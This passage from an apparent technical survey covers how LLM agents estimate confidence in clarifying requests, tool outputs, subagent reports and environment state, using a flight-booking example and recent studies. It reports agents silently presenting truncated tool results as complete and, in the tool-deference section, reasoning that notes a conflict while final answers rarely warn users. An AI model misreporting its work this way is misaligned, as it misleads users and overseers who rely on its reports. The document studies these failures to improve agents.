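| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

On ALFWorld, the second score raised mean F1 by 73% over the first baseline and by 36% over the second. On WebShop, it raised F1 for every model, but GPT-5.1 still reached only 0.15 because the model asked about roughly one in ten of the incomplete goals. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raised the mean F1 scores by no more than 0.03.

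These mean scores look less impressive next to an agent that always asks. With half of the goals incomplete, that agent catches every gap and half of its questions are warranted, so its F1 is 0.67. The two-score method barely beats this on ALFWorld and falls well short on WebShop. F1 slightly understates the method's performance because it gives no credit for leaving a complete goal alone. Accuracy does, and always asking gives an accuracy of 0.50. The two-score method clearly improves on that on ALFWorld, with an average of 0.68, but not on WebShop, where it averages 0.49. GPT-OSS-120B did worse than chance on WebShop. Its precision and recall imply that it asked questions for roughly a quarter of the incomplete goals and four in five of the complete ones.

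The prompts also differed in more than the number of scores. The baseline prompts told the agent to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. The two-score prompt added the described scale, a rule that the agent must ask above the threshold, and an instruction to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option. Any of these could have improved the agents' questions without the second score. A control with the same instructions but no second score would separate the effects.

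Mean task success across five benchmarks, including unmodified tasks, fell from 28.6% to 27.0% with the second score. Agents that kept a single score in memory averaged 27.8%. Matsnev calls the drop capability dilution and attributes it to the model having to divide a fixed reasoning budget between the task and the reports. Success fell most on REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites (from 32.1% to 19.2%), but rose slightly on standard ALFWorld. Each overall mean covers about 2,500 runs, so if the runs are independent, the overall fall of 1.6 points is only a little more than one standard error and could be noise.

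Better questions didn't lead to more completed tasks, even though the simulation supplied the full goal whenever an agent asked about an incomplete one. Averaged over the five models, success on the modified shopping tasks was 10.0% with one score and 10.3% with two, and on the modified household tasks it fell from 41.2% to 37.3%. A task confidence score helps an agent detect missing information, but not ask a targeted question or use the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of coding agents, treats these as three separate abilities.

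### Comparing clarified versions of the request

A builder can also estimate task confidence without asking the model for a rating. In input clarification ensembling, which Matsnev cites as related to the two-score method, a model writes several clarified versions of the request, each filling the gaps in one plausible way. The agent then plans its action for each version, several times if possible. If the results differ between versions, the original request left open something that affects the action.

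Let $p_k(y)$ be the distribution of results $y$ for clarified version $k$, out of $K$ versions. The total entropy splits into two parts:

$$H\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Bigr) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k) + D.$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that remains once the request is clear. $D$ measures how much the results differ between the clarified versions. The formula has the same form as the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but with clarified requests in place of candidate models, so a single fixed language model is enough to compute it.

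Suppose that six of ten clarified versions name 9 October and four name 16 October. The agent plans the change five times for each version, and one of the five plans calculates a fee of €60 instead of €45. The total entropy is 1.69 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Of this, 0.72 bits come from the fee, which varies between plans for the same version, so they belong to output confidence. The other 0.97 bits come from the date, which varies between versions. A router could use the share of versions that lead to the agent's chosen booking, here 0.6, as the task confidence.

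One advantage is that gaps with no effect on the result don't lower the score. If the message leaves open whether the trip is for work or a holiday, but the agent would choose the same flight either way, the versions agree. But the comparison has to cover the whole action, because comparing only the fees would show no difference between the two Fridays.

The example needs 50 plans as well as the clarified versions. The agent doesn't have to repeat this at every step, since the request changes only when the customer writes again. But it should look up the customer's bookings first, because a model that hasn't seen the second Friday is unlikely to write a version that mentions it. Even then, the model can miss an interpretation. The six-to-four split also reflects what the model tends to write, which may differ from what customers tend to mean.

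*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) proposes a related score, IntentSim, which uses the similarity between possible intents to decide when a clarifying question is worth asking. The paper reports improvements across a wide range of language tasks and models.

### Choosing the most informative question

Once an agent has several readings of a request, it can give each a probability and use the probabilities to choose which question to ask. Suppose the flight on 16 October leaves at 21:40, so "the morning" might also mean the following morning. The agent then has three possible readings and two questions it could ask. The probabilities are again invented.

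| What the customer wants | Probability | Reply to "The 9th or the 16th?" | Reply to "That same day or the day after?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the flight on 9 October to that morning | 0.55 | The 9th | Same day |
| Move the flight on 16 October to that morning | 0.30 | The 16th | Same day |
| Move the flight on 16 October to Saturday morning | 0.15 | The 16th | Day after |

The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the current entropy of the beliefs $b$ minus the average entropy after the reply $r$:

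$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, H(b \mid r).$$

The current entropy is 1.41 bits. If the agent asks about the date, there is a 55% chance that the answer is "the 9th", which leaves only one possible intent. There is a 45% chance that the answer is "the 16th", which leaves two intents with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.45 × 0.92 = 0.41 bits, so asking is expected to reduce the entropy by 0.99 bits.

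If the agent asks about the day instead, the answer "same day" has a probability of 85% and leaves 0.94 bits of doubt about which Friday. The expected remaining doubt is 0.80 bits and the gain is 0.61 bits, so the agent should ask about the date first. It would then need 1.45 questions on average to remove all doubt, compared with 1.85 if it started with the day. A single message offering all three options would gain the full 1.41 bits, and is probably what a good human agent would send.

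Information gain doesn't measure how much each doubt matters. If the customer had four equally likely seat preferences, asking about the seat would gain two bits, more than asking about the date, although a wrong seat matters far less than a wrong flight. The usual remedy is to use value of information, which is how much an answer would improve the expected result, minus a penalty for asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) derives information gain as the special case in which asking carries no penalty and reducing uncertainty is the only goal.

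In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands from the user. In tests across four domains, including flight booking, the agent matched or outperformed the best manually tuned alternatives, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility where questions demanded a lot of effort.

For agents that call tools, the list of intents can come from the tool's parameters. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026) have a model propose candidate calls and mark any parameter the request leaves open. A parameter with a stated value gets a certainty of 1, an open one with $n$ possible values gets $1/n$, and an open one with unlimited values gets 0.0001. The certainty of a call is the product of its parameters' certainties. With two bookings to choose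 from, the call for each Friday would start at 0.5.

Their agent, SAGE-Agent, scores a question by how much the answer would raise the expected certainty of the best call. With the probabilities in the table, the agent would have a 0.55 chance of being right without asking. The date question would raise that by 0.30, to 0.85, and the day question would raise it by 0.15, to 0.70. The agent subtracts a penalty for returning to a detail it has already asked about, and it stops asking when the best remaining question scores less than a tenth of the leading call's certainty.

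Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent with simulated users in five domains, including travel. With GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, it got 59.7% of the tool calls right, including their parameters, and asked 1.39 questions per task. A basic agent that could ask questions got 42.9% right and asked 2.68 per task, while the best alternative got 55.7% right and asked 2.56. SAGE-Agent's advantage over the best alternative is therefore clearer in the number of questions than in the share of correct calls. When the request was already complete, SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task, the fewest of the GPT-4o agents, but a real customer would find most of those questions pointless.

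The clean separation that Suri and colleagues describe between what the user wants and what the model predicts depends on the model marking any parameter the user left unspecified. If it fills in 9 October without accounting for the other booking, that parameter counts as stated and its certainty is 1. Suri and colleagues note that language models often invent missing arguments, the failure that a task confidence score is supposed to catch.

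Training may reduce that problem and would also avoid the extra reporting that Matsnev blames for lower success. Suri and colleagues rewarded a model for making correct tool calls confidently and for asking questions when its certainty was low. In the best of three training runs, a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 36.5% to 65.2% on When2Call, a test of whether to call a tool, ask, decline or answer directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal.

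### Coding agents that ask or assume

In software tasks, researchers can measure how much guessing hurts an agent's results, because tests show whether the code does what the user wanted. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) removed information from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and let agents ask for it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single agent that both wrote the code and decided when to ask resolved 61.2% of the tasks. The rate rose to 69.4% when a separate agent watched the run for missing information while the first wrote the code.

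*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on the June revision of the study, reports that the same model resolved 54.8% of tasks without asking questions and 70.4% with complete instructions, so the two-agent system recovered nearly all of the loss from incomplete instructions. The system asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks. It resolved 76.9% of the rest, close to the 77.6% resolved there by the agent that asked no questions, which suggests that it lost little by not asking.

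This result offers a way around capability dilution. A separate detector can use its whole reasoning budget on the request, so the agent doing the work doesn't have to divide its own. This requires additional model calls, and adding a second agent doesn't guarantee that the system will ask sparingly. According to the blog, the same system running on Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of tasks, with 8.7 questions on each of them compared with Claude's 3.1. It resolved the same 69.4% overall.

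Later results are less encouraging about leaving the decision to the model. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that direct prompting and Edwards and Schuster's approach often miss necessary questions on another coding benchmark, ClarifyCodeBench. Its own method had the highest F1 for all four models tested, with the same limit of five questions. Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, found a much larger gap between performance with full and partial information than Edwards and Schuster did. Agents solved 80–90% of its problems in at least one of three attempts when they had full information, but the best solved only about 30% when they had partial information and a tool for asking a human. Scale AI attributes much of this gap to agents failing to recognise that their context lacks the information they need.

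Agents also differ in when they ask questions. According to the blog, an agent that could ask but had no detector asked 97.6% of its questions early in the run. Edwards and Schuster's single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late, after it had presumably committed to an approach, while the version with a separate detector asked mostly in the early and middle stages. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that value-of-information theories predict that timing matters, but that earlier work on language-model agents hadn't measured the effect. The best time for the flight agent to ask is probably after it has opened the account and before it compares fares, when it knows that there are two Fridays but hasn't yet done work that may be for the wrong one.

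All of these rates come from benchmarks, so they don't show how often a deployed agent stops to ask its customers. A company can measure that in its own logs. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a long answer, uses a language model to classify each response to a vague query by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. Stated assumptions are worth counting separately because their risk depends on the task. The reader of a research report can ask for a new version, but a customer who reads "I assumed you meant 9 October" may already have lost the seat.

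## Estimating how far to trust a tool's output

Suppose the customer replies that they mean 9 October. The request is now clear, but the agent gets all its information about fares, flights and ticket rules from tools. A single confidence score for a tool call combines four questions that can have different answers.

| Question | How it can go wrong in the flight example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
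| Is a call needed? | The agent quotes a change fee from memory | The agent's text and instructions |
| Is this the right tool? | It searches fares for new bookings, which exclude the change fee | The call and the tool descriptions |
| Are the arguments right? | It enters 10 October | The call and the request |
| Is the returned content true and complete? | The list omits two morning flights | Outside the agent's model |

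The agent decides whether to call a tool, which tool to use and what arguments to enter, so doubt about those decisions belongs to output confidence. Tool confidence covers only whether the returned content is true and complete. For example, if the agent enters the wrong date in a flight search, the tool can still return an accurate list of flights for that date. Even when the agent makes the call correctly, the tool can return an incomplete list.

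### Detecting a bad call before it runs

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) distinguishes choosing a non-existent or irrelevant tool from calling a tool with wrong, missing or invented arguments. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026), Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a probe to detect both kinds of error, as well as cases where the agent answered without using a tool it needed.

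The probe's labeled examples came from recorded conversations that included a reference tool call. That call was removed, and the model wrote its own. The model's call counted as bad if its function name or arguments differed from the reference, so nobody had to label examples by hand. The probe is a small neural network that takes the model's last-layer activations at the start of the function name and at the closing bracket, along with their average over the arguments. It estimates the probability that the call is bad, and one minus that probability is the confidence score.

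The table compares the probe with a simpler check that samples three calls and measures whether they agree.

| Model | Calls that were bad | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of accepting every call | Bad calls the probe caught | Probe's alarms that were warranted | Bad calls that sampling caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 86% | 76% | 53% | 86% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 73% | 57% | 61% | 71% | 73% |
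| Qwen-7B | 17% | 74% | 83% | 62% | 34% | 45% |

The probe missed nearly half of the bad calls for the model on which it reached its headline accuracy of 86%. For Qwen-7B, accepting every call would have been more accurate than using the probe. Healy and colleagues claim that the probe has higher recall than sampling for all three models, but they use the probe's average recall over good and bad calls. On bad calls alone, sampling had higher recall for two of the models. For those two models, the reported totals also match the whole dataset, not the 20% set aside for testing, so the figures may include training examples.

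The probe could still serve as a first filter, since it needs no extra generation. But it gives a single score for all types of error, so the router can't use it to distinguish a wrong tool from a wrong date. It also runs before the tool returns anything, so it can't assess the content of the tool's output.

### Why the model's probabilities say little about the content

A model's token probabilities describe only the text it generates, so they don't cover the fare list a tool returned. Oh and colleagues suggest using an auxiliary model to approximate how tools and users respond. This could better predict what a tool will return, but a predictable return can still be wrong. Lin and colleagues argue that no amount of introspection on the model can estimate the uncertainty from noisy tools.

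That is too strong where the model could have worked out the answer itself. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced the results of arithmetic problems with wrong numbers and trained probes on three models' activations after the first tool result. The probes separated correct from wrong results almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.993. A model can roughly estimate the product of two numbers, so a wrong product is detectable in its activations, but it has no similar basis for estimating an airline's fare on a particular Friday.

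### Evidence from outside the model

Error codes and schema checks, which test whether a return has the expected fields and data types, are the simplest evidence to collect. A timeout or a missing price field shows that something is wrong, but the absence of such errors is much weaker evidence that the output is right. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) found this in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, which audited 15 scientific tools for calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or altered information without warning. In one example, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as the full set.

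The audit confirmed 91 such failures and traced 52 to the tool's programming interface and 25 to the wrapper, the code that connects the agent to that interface. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. The agents usually reported visible failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be truncated. The audit tested failures that the documentation gave reason to suspect, so it doesn't show how often ordinary calls fail.

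A tool's past error rate includes silent failures if someone checks a sample of its old outputs against a reliable record. The sample has to be fairly large. If 19 of 20 outputs were right, the estimated accuracy is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. If 190 of 200 were right, the interval runs from about 91% to 98%.

The past calls also need to resemble the current one. Suppose the fare tool never returns more than 20 flights, and 95% of past calls were for routes with fewer flights than that. It returned a complete list in 95% of past calls, but its list is always incomplete for busy routes. A builder who knows about the limit can count the rows and set a low confidence whenever there are exactly 20.

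Plausibility limits catch gross errors, such as a negative fee or a "morning" departure at 15:00, but not a believable value attached to the wrong thing. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives the example of a revenue figure that is correct but belongs to a different store. In the flight example, a €45 fee could be a normal amount but apply to another fare class.

A second source can catch that kind of error only if its mistakes are independent of the tool's. Tao and Yin altered tool results while leaving the underlying tables intact. An ordinary second attempt often recovered the right answer when they altered only the first result. When they altered later results too, agents ran a check and still adopted the wrong answer. So a log that records only that the agent "verified" a result isn't good evidence that the result is correct.

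Provenance, the record of where a result came from and when, helps show whether two sources are independent. Two travel sites that disagree with the fare tool count as one source if both copy the same feed. Provenance also shows whether the fare came from the airline or from a reseller's stored copy.

The router should use this evidence directly, because telling the model about it has little effect. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to wrong search results and told six models to consider the labels. On average, the models used the wrong content in 75.4% of cases without labels, 74.9% when it was labeled "High" and 70.3% when it was labeled "Low". When the label was a numerical reliability of 0.10, the rate was 71.5%.

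### Updating the score when a second source disagrees

Suppose the fare tool returns that the customer's ticket can be changed, and 95% of its returns of this kind are right. The agent then looks up the ticket in a second source that is right 90% of the time, and finds that it can't be changed. Let $T$ mean that the tool is right and $C$ that the second source contradicts it. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(T \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(C \mid T)\,P(T) + P(C \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 0.68.$$

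If the tool is right, the second source can contradict it only by making a mistake, which has a probability of 0.10. If the tool is wrong, the second source contradicts it by being right, which has a probability of 0.90. After the contradiction, the tool is still more likely to be right than the second source, but confidence in it has fallen from 0.95 to 0.68, below the router's threshold of 0.75. If the two had agreed, confidence in the tool would have risen to 0.994.

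The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Only two answers are possible, so one of two conflicting sources must be right.
- The 95% applies to this kind of return and not just to the tool's returns overall.
- The second source is right 90% of the time whether or not the ticket can be changed.
- The second source is no more likely to be wrong when the tool is wrong.

The last assumption is the most likely to fail. The table shows what happens if the second source keeps its 90% accuracy but some of the other assumptions change.

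| Situation | Tool confidence after a contradiction | Tool confidence after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, two possible answers | 0.68 | 0.994 |
| Independent errors, many possible answers | 0.66 | Close to 1 |
| Two possible answers, and the second source is wrong in half of the cases where the tool is wrong | 0.75 | 0.97 |

When a question has many possible answers, such as a fee in euros, both sources may be wrong in different ways, which slightly lowers the confidence after a contradiction. Agreement is stronger evidence in this case, because two independent mistakes rarely produce the same number. If the sources share errors, agreement is weaker evidence, and the remaining doubt is nearly five times as large as it would be if their errors were independent. If the second source copies the tool's database, agreement adds nothing and the confidence stays at 0.95.

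A third independent source with 90% accuracy would bring the confidence back to 0.95 if it agreed with the tool, because it would cancel the second source. If it also contradicted the tool, the confidence would fall to 0.19.

This update works for a single claim but not for the completeness of a list. If another source shows a real 07:10 flight that the fare tool left out, the tool's list is incomplete. But if both sources show the 08:30 flight, that is almost no evidence of whether either list is complete.

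### Search raises confidence in wrong answers

An agent may also report a confidence after using a tool, but this number does not necessarily measure the tool's reliability. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how tools change the reported confidence. They compared evidence tools such as search, which bring in outside information, with verification tools such as code interpreters, which run a program and return its result.

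The test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in three settings: without tools, with a tool that the prompt told it how to use, and after reinforcement learning that trained it to use the tool by rewarding correct answers. The search questions came from two sets of factual questions, NQ and HotpotQA, and the code questions came from three sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the mean stated confidence on questions that the model got wrong in all three settings, so lower is better.

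| Tool | Question set | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | NQ | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search | HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code | AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code | AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code | MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident in them, even though training improved accuracy with both tools. On NQ, for example, accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after training, but the model was also more confident in its remaining mistakes.

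Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, which can make the model less confident. A search nearly always returns something, and the model becomes more confident because it has searched, even when the passages only share words with the question. The fare tool is similar to search, because it returns a tidy list whether or not the list is complete.

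The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the task, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. The mathematics scores also started higher, so they had more room to fall. The model still wasn't well calibrated when it used code. After training, it solved only 18% of the AIME 2024 problems, but its mean confidence on the wrong answers in the comparison was still 0.87.

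To reduce the overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues added confidence to the training reward. If $q$ is the stated confidence, an obvious choice is to reward a correct answer with 1 and subtract the squared distance between $q$ and the outcome. However, a correct answer with $q = 0$ then earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with $q = 0$, so the model loses little by giving up on hard questions. With this reward, accuracy on NQ fell from 43.1% to 22.3%, although ECE also fell, from 0.53 to 0.09. Their alternative keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

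$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The positive constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much confidence matters. A correct answer now always earns at least 1, and a wrong answer earns at most 0. Accuracy on NQ rose to 45.5%, ECE fell to 0.30 and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. Rescaling the original scores reduced ECE only to 0.50. The method also helped the code agent, but its ECE on AIME 2024 was still 0.57.

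These results cover models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and questions with short answers. The method trains a single confidence score for the whole answer, so it can't replace a separate score for the tool even if it works for larger models.

### When a tool contradicts what the model knows

The model's own knowledge can also act as a second source. Yang and colleagues tested how agents use this knowledge by giving 14 models plausible but wrong results from web search, a code executor and a subagent (another language model that does part of the work and reports back). They also recorded which questions each model could answer without the tool.

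| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Wrong return used | Wrong return used on questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Subagent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

More capable models did better, but on a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each still used the wrong search result about half of the time. When they had answered correctly without searching, they used the wrong result in 33% to 40% of cases.

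Some of this deference is reasonable. If search were right 95% of the time and the model 55%, with independent errors and many possible answers, search would be right in about 90% of their disagreements. Under the same assumptions, if the code executor were right 95% of the time and the model 85%, the executor would be right in about 74% of disagreements. The agents had no way to know that every tool output in the test was wrong, so using those outputs often doesn't by itself prove poor judgement.

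When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the models still used it in 12.6% of cases. In arithmetic, six models used 40.2% of the wrong numbers when a tool returned them but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. The two conditions also differed in whether the agent could call tools, so labeling the numbers as tool output may not explain the whole gap.

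Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the arithmetic runs in which they went on to use the wrong number. Yet across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the final answers based on wrong tool outputs warned the user. A builder who can see the reasoning could therefore check it for mentions of a conflict and lower the tool score when they appear, since the final answer is likely to omit them.

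This also qualifies the finding that code lowers confidence. Xuan and colleagues note that a program can run successfully and still produce a wrong answer. The code executor in the arithmetic test gave no error message that might have lowered confidence.

Telling six models to compare search results with their own knowledge slightly reduced how often they used wrong ones, from 75.4% to 67.6%, but their accuracy when the results were correct fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to check conflicts with further tool calls reduced the use of wrong results only to 70.0%, but left accuracy with correct results unchanged.

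### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

A low tool score can mean that the agent has too little evidence or that its evidence conflicts. In the flight example, the agent has too little evidence if the fare tool returns 20 flights and nothing shows whether there are more. The evidence conflicts if the tool lists the ticket as changeable but the airline's rules don't allow changes.

A single probability can hide this difference. Oh and colleagues mention subjective logic as one way to represent trust in tool outputs. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With $r$ pieces of evidence for a claim and $s$ against, a common version is

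$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. With nine pieces of evidence on each side, belief and disbelief are 0.45 each and uncertainty is 0.10. If both answers were equally likely at the start, the probability is 0.5 in both cases, but only the second case has conflicting evidence to resolve. A simpler system could store the probability along with separate fields for missing evidence and conflicts.

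When evidence is missing, the agent needs to find another way to get it. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) tests agents in this situation. In one condition, repeating a query never restores the omitted facts, but a separate recovery tool returns them if the agent asks correctly. The flight agent could likewise search each hour of the morning separately, so that no list reaches 20 flights. If it can't get the evidence, it should report the gap.

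The agent also shouldn't let someone's assurance replace the record. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), one condition withheld a record, and another added the requester's claim that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. Agents responded more to this claim than to the record's absence. The claim may be true, but the agent should treat it as a separate source with its own error rate.

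When sources conflict, finding out why they disagree is more useful than collecting more of the same evidence. One may be older, cover a different fare class or copy a third source. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognize when not to act, counts it as a failure if an agent silently chooses one source and proceeds. In that test, the agent should tell the user about the discrepancy. If a tool keeps failing and there is no alternative, the agent should report the failure and mark which parts of its result can't be verified.

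### How a subagent's doubt gets lost

A subagent's report is also a tool output for the agent that receives it. Suppose the flight agent delegates the choice of a new flight, and the subagent returns "07:10, change fee €45". The subagent may have found two fare rules almost equally likely, one with a €45 fee and one with a €60 fee. The main agent receives the same text as if the subagent had been certain.

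Confidence laundering occurs when one agent's uncertain decision becomes a clean, well-formed result and the next agent trusts it too much (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*). The next agent can estimate how uncertain it is about the text, but it can't recover the alternatives that the first agent considered and left out. When Yang and colleagues tested agents on questions about long documents, the agents used false claims from a subagent's reading report 94.7% of the time, and nearly as often on questions they could answer correctly without the report.

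One remedy is to pass a confidence score with the subagent's report. Shi and colleagues found that including an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every receiving model they tested. But they argue that one number doesn't show why the subagent was unsure or what the next agent should do about it, so they propose passing on information from the subagent's internal activations.

In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered HotpotQA questions several times, and semantic entropy measured its uncertainty. The model's activations predicted semantic entropy better than its answer, a single score or a description in words did. But semantic entropy misses mistakes the model repeats, and the experiment tested only one small model. The method also requires access to activations and compatible models, which rules it out for many systems.

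A structured report is more practical. The subagent could return the flight and fee, the alternative it rejected, the sources it used and a separate score for each of its four doubts. The main agent shouldn't use the subagent's output confidence as its own tool confidence, because output confidence is scored on the assumption that the subagent understood its instructions and had accurate information. The subagent may have calculated the €45 fee correctly but for the wrong fare class. Tool confidence in the report has to account for that possibility, and the main agent can check part of it by comparing the fare class in the report with the one on the customer's ticket.

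## Estimating whether assumptions about the outside world still hold

A fare list can be accurate and complete when the tool returns it and wrong half an hour later. Real environments change independently of the agent's actions, as the survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, and the agent usually learns of a change only by reading the data again. Until then it relies on assumptions that it rarely states:

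- Whatever it read earlier, such as a file, an account balance or a seat count, is unchanged.
- Its last action took effect.
- Nobody else is working on the same records.
- It is working in the system it thinks it is in, for example the live booking system and not a test copy.

Environment confidence covers these assumptions, but not data that was already wrong when the agent read it.

### Listing the assumptions

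The first step is to write down each assumption with its source, the time the source was read and the action that depends on the assumption. Suppose it is 10:40 and the flight agent is about to change the booking (the numbers are again invented).

| Assumption | Source | Read at | Action that depends on it | Confidence at 10:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 07:10 flight has a free seat | Seat data | 10:00 | Changing the booking | 0.72 |
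| The booking is unchanged | Customer's account | 09:58 | Changing the booking | 0.99 |
| The change fee is €45 | Fare rules | 10:10 | Quoting the fee, changing the booking | 0.99 |
| No colleague is handling the request | None | Never | Changing the booking | Unknown |
| This is the live booking system | None | Never | Every change | Unknown |

The software around the model handles every tool call, so it can fill in the sources and times. It can't easily determine which assumptions each action depends on, but a developer can list them by hand for the few actions that change something.

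The agent has no readings for the last two rows, so it can't make an estimate yet. It first has to look for a colleague's open case on the account and query the system for its identity. If the call that changes the booking times out, the agent also doesn't know whether the change went through, so it should look at the booking before trying again.

### How quickly a reading goes out of date

For an assumption with a reading behind it, the simplest estimate uses the reading's age. If changes that would make the assumption false happen independently at a constant average rate $\lambda$, the probability that none has happened after time $t$ is

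$$c_{\text{env}}(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

At 0.5 changes an hour, a 40-minute-old reading still holds with probability $e^{-0.5 \times 2/3} = 0.72$. The formula also gives the age at which the agent would have to read the seat data again, which is 35 minutes for a threshold of 0.75.

The rate should count only changes that matter to the assumption. If customers buy seats one at a time, at an average rate of 0.5 seats an hour, and the flight had one free seat at 10:00, the confidence that a seat is still free at 10:40 is 0.72. If the flight had two free seats, the assumption fails only after two sales, and the confidence is 0.96.

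A builder can estimate the rate from pairs of readings of the same item. If 144 of 200 seat readings were still valid 40 minutes later, the share is 0.72 and the rate is $-\ln(0.72)/(2/3) = 0.49$ an hour. The system gains another pair each time the agent rereads an item before acting, so labels for this score are much easier to collect than labels for task confidence, which only the customer can supply.

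The formula's weak point is its assumption of a constant rate. Suppose half of the flights sell out at a rate of 0.1 an hour and the other half at 0.9. Using the average rate of 0.5, the formula gives a confidence of 0.72 after 40 minutes, which is close to the true average of 0.74. But the confidence should be 0.94 for the quiet flights and 0.55 for the busy ones. A builder can reduce this error by estimating separate rates, for example by route and by days to departure. Scheduled changes need their own rule, because if the airline reloads its fares at 14:00, a fare from 13:55 may be useless by 14:05.

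### The belief state

Decision theory has a general version of this estimate. A belief state is a probability distribution over the states that the agent can't see directly, given everything it has done and observed. It belongs to a model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the belief $b$ in each possible new state $s'$ becomes

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s)}{P(o \mid b_t, a)}.$$

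The sum accounts for how the state may have changed since the last update. The factor in front of it adjusts the result for what the agent has just observed, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The decay formula is the sum alone, applied to a flight that starts with a free seat and never regains one after selling out.

Suppose the belief that a seat is free has fallen to 0.72, and the agent then sees a results page that lists the flight as available. The page updates slowly, so it lists 98% of flights with seats but also 30% of flights without them. The new belief is

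$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.72}{0.98 \times 0.72 + 0.30 \times 0.28} = 0.89.$$

Lin and colleagues point out that POMDP methods generally assume known rules for how the state changes and what the agent will observe. A language model agent generally has no such rules for an airline's booking system. The assumption list is a workable substitute that tracks a few facts separately, without accounting for how they depend on one another.

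Many agents keep no explicit belief about the current state. The model infers the state from the history of actions and observations whenever it chooses an action, as *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes. Two histories can justify the same belief but lead to different actions because their wording differs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) therefore keeps the belief in a separate program and shows the model only that belief, not the history.

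In *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model keeps a list of short written claims about the environment and labels each on a seven-step scale that includes "confirmed", "probable" and "unknown". A second model chooses the action from the goal, the claims and the latest observation. After training on text games, the version with 3 billion parameters completed 72.8% of tasks, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. The version with 4 billion parameters completed 79.3%, compared with 74.0%.

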